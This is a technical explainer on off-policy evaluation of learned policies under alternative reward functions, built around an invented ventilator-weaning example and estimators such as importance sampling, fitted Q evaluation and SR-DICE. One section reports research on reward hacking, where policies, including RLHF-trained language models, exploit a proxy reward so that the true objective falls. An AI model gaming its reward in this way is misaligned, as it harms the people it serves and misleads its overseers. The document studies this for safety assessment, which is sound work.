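# Off-policy evaluation of learned policies under alternative reward functions, and its use as safety evidence

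## What is off-policy evaluation, and why change the reward?

Off-policy evaluation is a family of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision rule would perform, using only records of decisions that a different rule made. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward over a series of decisions. A website operator may want to know how well a new rule for choosing advertisements would work before switching to it, and doctors may want to know the same about a new rule for choosing treatments. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) use both examples in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, and explain that people need a forecast before they deploy a rule because a bad one can be costly or dangerous.

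Most such forecasts use the measure of success that came with the records, but an outside assessor often needs a different one. If a developer built a rule to get patients off breathing machines sooner, a regulator will want to know how many patients the rule would hurt, and the developer's score may not measure that.

### The terms, with a ventilator as the example

Intensive-care doctors must decide when to take a patient off a ventilator (weaning) and how much sedative to give until then. Long ventilation is associated with pneumonia, delirium and higher mortality. If the tube comes out too early, doctors may have to put it back (reintubation), which can cause severe discomfort and an even longer stay. Clinicians disagree about the best protocol. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) tried to learn a protocol from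 past hospital records.

The *state* is the information available to the decision rule at a given moment. In this study it was a list of 32 numbers, including the patient's age and weight, vital signs, ventilator settings, sedative doses, time on the ventilator and number of intubations so far. The *action*, chosen every ten minutes, was one of eight: ventilator on or off, combined with one of four levels of sedation. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *behaviour policy* is the one that produced the actions in the logged data, here the clinicians' combined habits, which nobody had written down as a rule. The *target policy* is the one being evaluated, here the program's recommendations.

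A *reward function* assigns a number to each state and action. Prasad and colleagues used one that rewarded steady vital signs and successful removal of the breathing tube, and penalized time on the ventilator and reintubation. Seven constants set how much each part counted. A reward that comes with the data, as this one does, is the *logged reward*. An *alternative reward function* scores the same states and actions differently, for example by giving minus one for each reintubation and zero for everything else.

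After each action, the patient moves to a new state. The probabilities of moving to each state are unknown, but are assumed to depend only on the current state and action. States, actions, rewards and these probabilities together form a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definitions, and also uses a patient's health as an example of a state and the choice of medication as an example of an action.

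### Value as reward averaged over occupancy

The *value* of a policy is the total reward that it would collect on average. Future rewards usually count for less than present ones: a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Multiplying the total by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average per step, which is easier to read. On that scale the value of policy π under reward function R is

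J(π, R) = (1 − γ) · E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E stands for the average over everything that chance could bring while π is in charge.

This sum can be regrouped. At step t, the expected reward is each pair's reward R(s, a) times the probability that the patient is in state s and receives action a at that step, added up over all pairs. The same pair turns up again at other steps, always with the same reward. Collecting all the terms that belong to one pair leaves R(s, a) multiplied by

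μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a, under π)

which is the *occupancy measure* of π: how often, on average and with the discount applied, the policy reaches state s and takes action a there. The value is then

J(π, R) = Σ μ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

with the sum running over all pairs of state and action. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it in this form. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a split into two steps, the first independent of the reward and the second linear in it. The policy, together with the way patients respond to it, appears only in μ. The reward appears only in R. Evaluating a policy under another reward function rests on that separation.

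The separation holds only if the reward depends solely on the state and the action, and some harms depend on more than that. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, returned to the ventilator with a simpler set-up that had hourly steps, two actions (on or off), and penalties for long ventilation, for reintubation and for abnormal vital signs off the machine. With their γ of 0.9, an event 24 hours after a decision keeps about 8% of its weight, and one 48 hours after it keeps less than 1%, although a reintubation may come two or three days after the tube comes out. They address this by applying the penalty to every off-ventilator hour that precedes a later reintubation, but this makes the reward depend on what happens next, and so on the policy. An assessor can instead apply the penalty when the tube goes back in and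 choose a γ closer to 1, though changing γ also changes the occupancy measure.

### The four cases

An assessor may change the policy, the reward, both or neither. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that patients are either ready or not ready to breathe unaided. The table shows each policy's occupancy measure, as a share of patient-hours, alongside two reward functions. The developer's gives one point for every hour off the ventilator, and an assessor's takes away one point for every hour an unready patient spends off it.

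| State and action | Clinicians | New policy | Developer's reward | Harm reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not ready, on ventilator | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Not ready, off ventilator | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | −1 |
| Ready, on ventilator | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ready, off ventilator | 0.18 | 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each occupancy column by each reward column, row by row, and adding up gives four values.

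| | Developer's reward | Harm reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' policy | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| New policy | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The new policy is two and a half times as good as the clinicians by the developer's measure, but it does five times as much harm by the assessor's.

An analyst can easily fill in the clinicians' row from real records, because the logs are a sample of what happens under the clinicians' policy. The analyst computes the new reward at every logged step, adds it up for each patient and averages over patients. The result has an ordinary margin of error, and the method works as long as the records contain what is needed to compute the new reward. Prasad and colleagues evaluated the clinicians this way in their 2019 comparison. Analysts can also audit a deployed learned system for harm this way, using its own logs.

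The new policy's row cannot be calculated the same way, because in practice the first table would have no "New policy" column. *Off-policy* refers to this missing data. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes on-policy evaluation, which estimates the value of the policy that generated the data, from off-policy evaluation, where there are no data from the policy being evaluated.

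Actions change later states, so an evaluation can't simply keep the logged states and replace the clinicians' actions with the new policy's. If the new policy would have taken a patient off the ventilator at noon, but the clinicians did not, the state logged at one o'clock describes a patient who was still on it. The policy from 2017 agreed with the hospital about the ventilator at roughly 85% of ten-minute steps, which leaves about twenty disagreements a day, and any of them could change the patient's later states in ways the record does not show. Estimators have to infer what would have happened under the new policy, for instance by giving extra weight to logged decisions that it would make more often than the clinicians did.

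Changing the reward as well as the policy adds no new kind of difficulty if the new reward can be computed from the logged states and actions, but it can make the estimate much less reliable. In the example, the developer's score depends on two rows that contain 20% of the clinicians' hours, while the harm score depends entirely on one row that contains 2% of them.

All four values are averages over a population. *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making* (Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez, 2021) points out that off-policy evaluation normally estimates whether new patients would do better under one treatment rule than under another. Whether a particular past patient would have survived under a different rule is a counterfactual question, and answering it requires further assumptions about what caused that patient's outcome. An assessor can average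 within a subgroup, such as women, but the resulting value does not show what went wrong in a single case.

### Why an assessor would use another reward

Training rewards can leave out outcomes that matter for safety. Prasad and colleagues opened their 2017 paper with the dangers of long ventilation and heavy sedation, including delirium, drug dependence and death, but their reward has no term for any of these. They also excluded every admission that did not end in a successful discharge, reasoning that deaths in intensive care are mostly caused by factors other than weaning. That may be reasonable when building a tool, but a regulator who wants to know whether the tool would raise mortality needs a different reward and the excluded records.

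Even a reward with no obvious gap may be a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow of human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and rewards high average speed, which seems sensible because the two go together under typical human driving. They studied simulated traffic, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control, as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward on the behaviour of an ordinary "base" policy, but training hard on the proxy broke the correlation and left the true reward lower than the base policy's. They define *reward hacking* as this drop below the base policy's true reward.

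This can happen because a correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour is an average over that policy's occupancy measure, so states and actions that the base policy seldom reaches hardly affect it. Training on the proxy can shift the occupancy measure towards those states and actions. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) show in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward may be in states and actions the base policy never reaches. Close agreement between two rewards on the clinicians' records is therefore weak evidence that they will agree about a new policy, so the assessor has to estimate the new policy's value under the harm reward itself.

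It is harder to say how often proxies fail in this way. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small artificial environments, drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random, and trained policies to optimize the proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. That figure depends on how they drew the rewards, and it doesn't indicate how often hospital software would fail. But the experiments do show that the effect can occur without a specially contrived example.

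The alternative to estimating a policy's harm is to run the policy and count the injuries. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that running a policy may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. The objection is stronger for a harm reward than for most rewards, because a trial that measures how often a policy injures patients has to let it injure some.

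### Scoring a policy and training a new one

The question "How does the system do under the harm reward?" can mean two things, and the answers can be unrelated. An assessor may take the fixed policy π that somebody proposes to deploy and estimate J(π, R′), where R′ is the new reward function. Or a researcher may train a new policy π′ to maximize R′ and then estimate J(π′, R′).

In the ventilator example, a policy trained on the harm reward alone could score a perfect zero by leaving every patient on the machine forever. That score gives no information about the policy up for approval, which scores −0.10. Only the fixed-policy estimate is relevant to whether to approve it.

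Training a new policy for each reward still makes sense for a designer. To study the choice of reward, Prasad and colleagues in 2019 varied the weights on their three penalties, trained a policy for each set of weights, and asked which of those policies they could evaluate with confidence from the hospital's data.

Mixing up the two questions also makes a poor score hard to interpret. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that when a reward function is judged by the policy it produces, a poor result may mean that the reward is flawed or that training failed to find a good policy for it. Scoring a fixed policy avoids this ambiguity because the policy isn't retrained between scores. A researcher who does train a new policy on the logs also has to keep some of them back for evaluation, since Jiang and Li warn that their estimates stay unbiased only if the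 target policy does not depend on the samples used to evaluate it.

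## How do estimators correct for a different policy?

An analyst with logs from one policy can evaluate another by weighting or modelling. In weighting, the analyst counts each logged decision more or less heavily so that the logs resemble what the new policy would have produced. In modelling, the analyst uses the logs to learn what tends to follow each action, then estimates the new policy's results from that. Several estimators combine the two.

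### One decision

Suppose a clinic gives each patient one treatment, A or B, which either succeeds (reward 1) or fails (reward 0). The clinic picks B at random for 10% of patients, and a proposed policy would pick it for 90%.

| | Share in the logs | Share under the new policy | Importance weight | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1/9 | 0.5 |
| Treatment B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.7 |

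The new policy's true value is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.68, and the clinic's is 0.52. The analyst doesn't know the success rates and has to estimate the 0.68 from 1,000 of the clinic's records.

*Importance sampling* multiplies each reward by an importance weight, which is the probability of the logged action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. It then takes the average:

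V_IS = (1/n) · Σ wᵢ rᵢ, with wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Here n is the number of records, π is the target policy and b is the behaviour policy. Treatment B appears in a tenth of the records, but each of those records counts nine times, so the treatment contributes as much as it would under the new policy. The estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions, only if the analyst knows the clinic's probability of choosing each treatment and the clinic sometimes gives every treatment the new policy might give.

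Any single estimate can still be far off. The 1,000 records contain about 70 successes under B, which account for 0.63 of the 0.68. If there happened to be 80, the estimate would rise by 0.09. The standard error, or typical distance from the true value, is about 0.072, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.54 to 0.82. Treating 1,000 patients under the new policy would reduce the standard error to 0.015.

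The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as a number of records:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for the clinic is about 123. In large samples, the effective sample size approaches n / (1 + χ²), where χ² is the variance of the weights and measures how far apart the two policies are. *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal* (2026) gives the matching result for sequences of decisions, where the variance of the weighted estimate scales with this χ²-divergence, which in general has no upper limit. The effective sample size is only a rough guide to precision because its formula doesn't include rewards. It is 123 for every reward function, but the plain importance-sampling estimate of the success rate is about as noisy as a direct trial on 42 patients.

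Much of that extra noise comes from the weights themselves. If the logs happen to contain 115 uses of B instead of 100, the weights add up to 1,133 instead of 1,000. Had every patient been cured, importance sampling would report a success rate of 113%. The *self-normalised* version divides by the sum of the weights:

V_SN = Σ wᵢ rᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards and cuts the standard error to 0.041, close to what 123 direct trials would give, but it introduces some bias. With a single record the weight cancels, and the formula returns that record's reward, which estimates the value of the clinic's policy rather than the new one. Thomas and Brunskill describe how the expected result moves from the first value towards the second as records accumulate. At 1,000 records the bias here is only about 0.0002. With few effective records it can matter for a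 safety assessment, because a new policy that does more harm than the clinic's will tend to look less harmful than it is.

A newer alternative subtracts a constant β from every reward before weighting, and adds it back afterwards:

V_β = β + (1/n) · Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − β)

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with the best choice of β this is at least as accurate as self-normalisation in large samples. Self-normalisation behaves like the same formula with β fixed at the policy's true value, which is usually not the best choice. They recommend switching from self-normalisation, especially where the two policies differ a lot. The clinic's two policies differ a lot, but both methods have a standard error of 0.041 because the best β (0.70) is close to the true value (0.68). The gain from switching depends on the distance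 between those two numbers as well as on the weights. *From Weighting to Modeling* (2026), also for single decisions, proposes two nonparametric estimators and reports lower variance than existing methods.

### Several decisions

Now let the clinic choose between A and B three times for each patient, with the same chances of success each time, and count the successes. The new policy's value is 3 × 0.68 = 2.04. Importance sampling over whole trajectories multiplies each patient's total reward by a single weight:

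V_traj = (ρ₀ · ρ₁ · … · ρ_{H−1}) · (r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^{H−1} r_{H−1})

where ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ) and H, the horizon, is the number of steps. (These formulas leave out the constant 1 − γ that puts values on a per-step scale.) The analyst averages the result over patients. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of the policy's choices and the patient's responses. Patients respond to a given treatment in the same way whoever chose it, so the responses cancel when one divides the two probabilities, and the analyst needs no model of the patients.

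The remaining weight is a product of H ratios, one for each decision. The new policy would give B three times in a row to 73% of patients, but the clinic does so for only one patient in 1,000, who gets a weight of 9³ = 729. About 37% of data sets of 1,000 patients contain no such patient, and the estimate then misses most of what the new policy does. The effective sample size drops from 123 for one decision to about 2 for three.

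*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives a general bound on the error of importance sampling. If the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the logging policy's never exceeds C, the product of these ratios over H steps can reach C^H, and the error bound for n trajectories grows with √(C^H / n). Doubling the horizon H therefore squares the factor C^H in the number of trajectories needed. The paper's example is a process with one state and two actions, where the logged actions were chosen at random. A modest data set contains enough information to evaluate "always take the first action", but importance sampling can use only the trajectories that contain only that action, which are about one in a million at 20 steps.

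*Per-decision importance sampling*, from Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, removes some of the product. A reward at step t cannot depend on later actions, so it needs only the ratios up to that step:

V_PD = Σₜ γᵗ · (ρ₀ · … · ρₜ) · rₜ

The ratios for steps after a reward average to one, so leaving them out removes noise without adding bias. This helps with early rewards but not with a reward that arrives at the end, such as a death before discharge, which is still multiplied by the whole product of ratios. Analysts can also self-normalise step by step, and Jiang and Li report that the field considers this version the most practical of the family. It is still subject to the same exponential growth in general.

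### Learning a value function

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids the product altogether. Its object is the Q-function, Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s if the target policy makes every later decision. The Bellman equation ties each value to the next one:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the target policy's action there. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, turned the equation into a loop of ordinary regressions:

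1. Start with an arbitrary guess for Q.
2. For each logged step, take the recorded reward and add γ times the current guess for the next state, using the action that the target policy would take there.
3. Fit a regression that predicts these sums from the state and action. The fitted function is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the final Q over the starting states, using the target policy's first actions.

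The method doesn't need behaviour probabilities. In the three-decision clinic, it also doesn't need a patient who received B three times, because each of the roughly 300 logged uses of B contributes to the estimate. But the state must contain everything that matters for what happens next. If earlier treatments change how a patient responds and the state omits them, the regression pools patients who would respond differently. Importance sampling over trajectories doesn't rely on this assumption.

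*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) shows that, with linear models, good coverage and a rich enough set of features, fitted Q evaluation has the lowest large-sample variance that any unbiased estimator could have. But the estimate is biased when the regression model cannot represent the true function, and Jiang and Li observe that the size of this bias is generally hard to work out from the data.

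It can diverge even when the model can represent the true function. Jiang and Xie recount a 1996 result by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showing that this can happen with unlimited data and a model with one adjustable number. Suppose one state always leads to a second, which leads back to itself, and no reward ever occurs, so every value is zero. The model predicts θ for the first state and 2θ for the second, which is exactly right when θ = 0. If the logs contain the two transitions equally often, each round of least squares replaces θ with 1.2γθ. With γ = 0.99, a starting guess of 1 grows to about 31 after twenty rounds.

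Each round has to fit sums built from the previous round's guess, and the model may be unable to represent those sums. Theorists usually rule this out by assuming Bellman completeness, which means that if the model can represent a function, it can also represent the result of applying one exact update to that function. A bigger model doesn't reliably help, because it adds functions whose updates the model must also represent.

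### Using a model and weights together

*Doubly robust estimation* starts from a model's prediction and uses weights to correct its errors. For one decision the contribution of each record is

V̂(s) + ρ · (r − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂ is the fitted model and V̂(s) is its average over the target policy's actions. Suppose the clinic's model wrongly predicts 50% success for both treatments. Modelling alone would give 0.50. But B's successes in the logs exceed the prediction by 0.2, and with a tenth of the records at a weight of 9 that adds 0.18, which brings the expected estimate to 0.68. The standard error is 0.045, against 0.041 with a perfect model. The remaining noise comes from the patients' outcomes, which no model can remove.

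Jiang and Li extended the formula to sequences by applying it at each step, working back from the last:

Vₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · (rₜ + γ Vₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The estimate stays unbiased whatever the model predicts, as long as the analyst knows the behaviour probabilities and fits the model on separate records. If the probabilities are only estimates, an accurate model can still keep the error low. If both the probabilities and the model are wrong, the error can be large.

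The ratios still multiply, because each Vₜ₊₁ is inside a bracket that is multiplied by ρₜ. A good model shrinks the quantities being weighted, but Jiang and Li's variance formula shows that the ratios still fully weight the randomness in rewards and in patients' next states, even when Q̂ is perfect. Thomas and Brunskill reduce the noise further by self-normalising the weights, which adds some bias. Their MAGIC estimator then blends the result with a purely model-based one, using the mixture with the lowest estimated mean squared error.

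*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) combines fitted Q evaluation with doubly robust estimation. The data do not include clinicians' probabilities of choosing each action, so the study estimates them from logged actions. It raises any estimate below 0.0001 to that value, which limits a one-step weight to roughly 10,000. It also truncates the cumulative weights and repeats the analysis without truncation as a check. Such limits reduce noise but introduce bias, because they understate how unusual some of the target policy's actions are.

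### Weights on single states and actions

The value of a policy is its reward averaged over its occupancy measure, so an analyst can reweight state-action pairs directly instead of whole trajectories. *Marginalised importance sampling* uses

J(π, R) = average over the logs of w(s, a) · R(s, a), with w(s, a) = μ_π(s, a) / μ_b(s, a)

where μ_b is the share of logged steps with that state and action. In the ventilator example, unready patients off the machine made up 2% of the clinicians' hours and 10% of the new policy's, so their weight is 5. Those hours contribute 0.02 × 5 × (−1) = −0.10, which is the new policy's harm score. The weight doesn't grow with the length of the stay.

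*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which weights based on long-run state visits are much smaller than trajectory weights. States are arranged in a circle, and the behaviour policy tends to step clockwise while the target policy tends to step anticlockwise to the same degree. Trajectory weights grow exponentially with the number of steps, but both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so the correct weight is the ratio of their action probabilities for a single step.

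In real problems nobody knows μ_π, and the analyst has to estimate the ratio. A policy can only be in a state if it started there or arrived from another one, and this bookkeeping gives an equation that the true weights satisfy for *every* function f:

average over the logs of w(s, a) · [f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′)] = (1 − γ) · average of f at the start

Here the target policy again chooses a′, and it also chooses the initial action. Liu and colleagues search for the weights that minimize the largest violation of a condition of this kind over a family of test functions. If the family is too narrow, wrong weights can satisfy the condition for every function in it and bias the estimate. If the logs contain few examples of what the target policy does often, the weights are large and noisy. Jiang and Xie add that the search becomes difficult with neural networks, and that this partly explains why practitioners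 have not taken to these methods.

Work since 2025 has mostly tried to make the ratio easier to estimate. *Average-DICE* (2025) averages the discounted products of ratios that led to each state. This needs no search, but the estimate for a rarely visited state still averages only a few noisy products. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) presents a method that resembles fitted Q evaluation but updates the weights instead of the values. It mainly requires a model that can represent the true ratio. Analysts still cannot tune the estimate on held-out data in the usual way, because the records do not include the correct weights. *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) therefore corrects the size of already fitted weights while keeping their order.

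They also use the ratio to correct fitted Q evaluation. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) weights each regression towards states and actions that the target policy would reach often. In the two-state case above, nearly all the weight moves to the second state, the multiplier falls from 1.19 to about 0.99, and the guess shrinks towards zero, as it should. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the ratio, and most of the support for it is mathematical. According to the same paper, ordinary fitted Q evaluation is still widely used because it is simple, and the sepsis study suggests this was still true in late 2026.

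### Changing the reward

The table gives standard errors for the clinic with 1,000 patients, along with the work that a new reward function would require.

| Estimator | One decision (true value 0.68) | Three decisions (true value 2.04) | Work for a new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory importance sampling | 0.072 | 1.64 | Average again with the same weights |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.072 | 0.71 | Average again with the same weights |
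| Marginalised importance sampling | 0.072 | 0.13 | Average again with the same weights |
| Doubly robust, accurate model | 0.041 | 0.36 | Refit the model, keep the weights |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.041 | 0.07 | Refit the model |

These figures make the last three methods look better than they are. They assume that the marginalised weights are known, that the doubly robust model is already accurate, and that a patient's condition never changes between decisions. In practice, errors in anything the analyst has to learn add to the total error.

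The weights depend on the two policies and, in the marginalised case, on how patients respond to treatment, but not on the reward. To score harm instead of success, an analyst replaces the column of rewards and averages again with the same weights. The best β for a baseline correction does depend on the reward, but recomputing it takes one line.

The reward is part of every regression target for a learned value function, so the analyst must refit the function from the start when the reward changes. In their driving experiments, Le and colleagues run fitted Q evaluation separately for the main objective and for each constraint, such as staying in lane. The sepsis study trains three models for each policy and averages them, so following that practice with five reward functions would require fifteen models per policy. The analyst must also repeat the checks, because Bellman completeness depends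 on the reward. A model that behaved well for time on the ventilator may diverge for reintubations.

The doubly robust estimator is unbiased for any Q̂ when the behaviour probabilities are known, so an analyst could keep the old model for a new reward function and change only the rewards. But a model of recovery times may predict injuries so badly that the estimate becomes noisier than it would be with no model.

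The Marginal Ratio estimator in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) weights each *outcome* by how often it would occur under the target policy relative to the policy that produced the data. In the clinic, a success would get a weight of 0.68 / 0.52 = 1.31 and a failure 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.67, both much closer to 1 than the ordinary importance weights of 9 and 1/9. Unlike ordinary weights, these don't carry over if injury replaces success as the outcome, so the analyst has to estimate new ones. Calculating the weights directly would require the success rate that the analyst is trying to find, so the method estimates them by regressing the ordinary importance weights on the outcome. When the outcome has only two values and the regression is a simple average, the result is identical to that of plain importance sampling.

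## Can one calculation serve many reward functions?

An assessor may want to score one policy for injuries, deaths and time on the ventilator, and may not settle on the penalties until late in a review. An analyst can estimate once how often the policy would visit each state and take each action there, then apply each reward function to that estimate without refitting a value function.

### Feature expectations

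Many reward functions are weighted sums of a few measurable quantities, or *features*. If R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃, where each φ is a feature and each w a fixed number, then averaging over the policy's behaviour leaves the weights untouched:

J(π, R) = w₁ · J(π, φ₁) + w₂ · J(π, φ₂) + w₃ · J(π, φ₃)

J(π, φ₁) is the average amount of the first feature that the policy produces, called the policy's *feature expectation*. The invented ventilator figures include three feature expectations for each policy, as shares of patient-hours.

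| Feature | Clinicians | New policy | Developer's weight | Assessor's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the ventilator | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Off the ventilator while not ready | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 | −5 |
| On the ventilator while ready | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | −1 |

The developer's weights reproduce the earlier scores of 0.20 and 0.50. This assessor also penalizes needless ventilation, but counts a dangerous hour as five times as bad as a needless one. With those weights, the clinicians score −0.40 and the new policy −0.60, so the ranking reverses. The break-even ratio, calculated from the same six numbers, is 2.5. If a dangerous hour counts for more than 2.5 needless ones, the new policy scores lower than the clinicians. A panel that can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree on whether it is above or below 2.5.

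A feature expectation is the policy's value under a reward equal to that feature, so any off-policy estimator can estimate it. A *general value function* is a value function that predicts some quantity other than the reward. Richard Sutton and co-workers developed the idea in papers from 2005 and 2011. An analyst could learn one for reintubations and another for hours of heavy sedation, then combine them at will. But the analyst has to choose the quantities in advance, and any harm left out needs a new function.

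### The successor representation

Using one feature for every state avoids that choice. Each feature is 1 in its own state and 0 everywhere else, so its expected total is the number of visits to that state. Peter Dayan introduced the resulting table in 1993 as the *successor representation*:

M(s, x) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = x) ], starting from state s

Here 1(sₜ = x) equals 1 when the patient is in state x at step t, and 0 otherwise. The value of starting in s is the sum over all states x of M(s, x) · R(x).

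Suppose that under some policy half of ventilated patients come off the machine each day. Of the patients who are off it, a fifth go back on the next day and the rest leave intensive care. Without discounting, the expected days in each state are:

| Patient's state today | Days on ventilator | Days off ventilator |
|---|---|---|
| On ventilator | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Off ventilator | 0.5 | 1.25 |

With a reward of minus one per ventilator day, a ventilated patient has a value of −2.5. To count reintubations instead, the analyst assigns 0.2 to each day off the machine and gets 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25 per patient, without having to relearn anything.

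The learning rule follows from a simple observation. Future visits from a state consist of one visit to that state today, plus the visits that follow from tomorrow's state:

M(s, ·) ← 1(s = ·) + γ · M(s′, ·)

In the example, a ventilated patient's days on the machine are 1 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. When the logs come from another policy, the analyst keeps a row for each state-action pair and uses the target policy's choice as the next action. This is the fitted Q evaluation update with a row of visit counts in place of the reward.

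Real problems have too many states for a table, so a neural network first compresses each state and action into a list of features, φ(s, a). A further network learns the *successor features* ψ(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature, by the same rule:

ψ(s, a) ← φ(s, a) + γ · ψ(s′, a′)

For a new reward R, the analyst uses linear regression to find weights w for which w · φ is close to R, then estimates the value as w · ψ. The compute-intensive training happens only once. However, successor features have the same weaknesses as fitted Q evaluation, including the risk of divergence, and a bad fit of ψ affects the estimates for every reward.

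### Turning successor features into importance weights

Marginalised importance sampling can also evaluate a policy under many reward functions at once, but its weights are hard to estimate. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) estimated the weights from successor features, using a method called SR-DICE.

They start from an expression that the correct weight minimizes. For each pair of state and action, take

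½ · μ_b · x² − μ_π · x

where μ_b is the pair's share of the logs and μ_π is its share under the target policy. The minimum lies at x = μ_π / μ_b, which is the importance weight. For unready patients off the ventilator the expression is 0.01x² − 0.10x, and its minimum is at 5, as it should be.

The logs do not contain μ_π, but the sum of μ_π · x over all state-action pairs is the target policy's value under a made-up reward x. Successor features give that value for any reward that is linear in the features, so an analyst can adjust x without relearning a value function each time. SR-DICE only has to fit a linear function at this step, where earlier methods had to train two networks against each other.

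An analyst could also estimate the value directly, without the weights, and Fujimoto and colleagues prove that both methods give the same estimate. Let Φ be a matrix with one row of features per logged step, r the column of logged rewards, n the number of steps, and ψ̄ the average successor features at the start.

- The direct route fits reward weights (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr by least squares, then multiplies them by (1 − γ)ψ̄.
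- SR-DICE computes ratio weights (1 − γ)n(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ψ̄, applies them to each logged step's features to get its importance weight, then averages the weighted rewards.

Both estimates equal (1 − γ) · ψ̄ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀr, whether or not the successor features ψ̄ are correct. If ψ̄ is wrong, both estimates are wrong by the same amount, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one. A developer who submits a reweighted estimate and a direct one from the same successor features has therefore submitted only one piece of evidence.

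The experiments compared SR-DICE with two earlier ratio methods, DualDICE and GradientDICE, and with "deep TD", which uses a neural network to learn a value function for one reward. They also included the naive guess that the target policy does exactly as well as the behaviour policy.

One set of tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which programs control jointed bodies. The most complex body, Humanoid, has a state of 376 numbers. In the easy version, the logs held 500,000 steps and the behaviour policy was only slightly noisier than the target. SR-DICE was more accurate than the other ratio methods on every body except Humanoid, where GradientDICE matched it, but the naive guess was often the most accurate of all. In the hard version, the logs held 50,000 steps and the behaviour policy acted at random a fifth of the time. Deep TD was the most accurate method in every environment of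 the hard version.

The other set used Atari video games, with a million logged steps per game and a behaviour policy that acted at random 10% of the time. DualDICE and GradientDICE diverged, and their estimates were often wrong by many orders of magnitude. SR-DICE, direct successor features and deep TD remained stable but biased, and on most games the naive guess clearly beat them all. When the logs came from a separately trained policy, direct successor features beat the naive guess on one game, Asterix. These results are weak for a method meant to detect how a new policy differs from the old one.

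Fujimoto and colleagues also tested changing the reward function. They generated 1,000 reward functions from randomly initialized neural networks and estimated the target policy's value under each, using the weights from the hard MuJoCo setting. They ran the target policy 100 times to get the true values. SR-DICE had the lowest error of the three ratio methods on more than 80% of the reward functions, and on more than 98% for Humanoid. The test did not include deep TD, and it excluded every reward function with a true value below 0.1 or above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reward function that counts a rare injury has a value close to zero, so the test excluded the kind a safety assessor is most likely to use.

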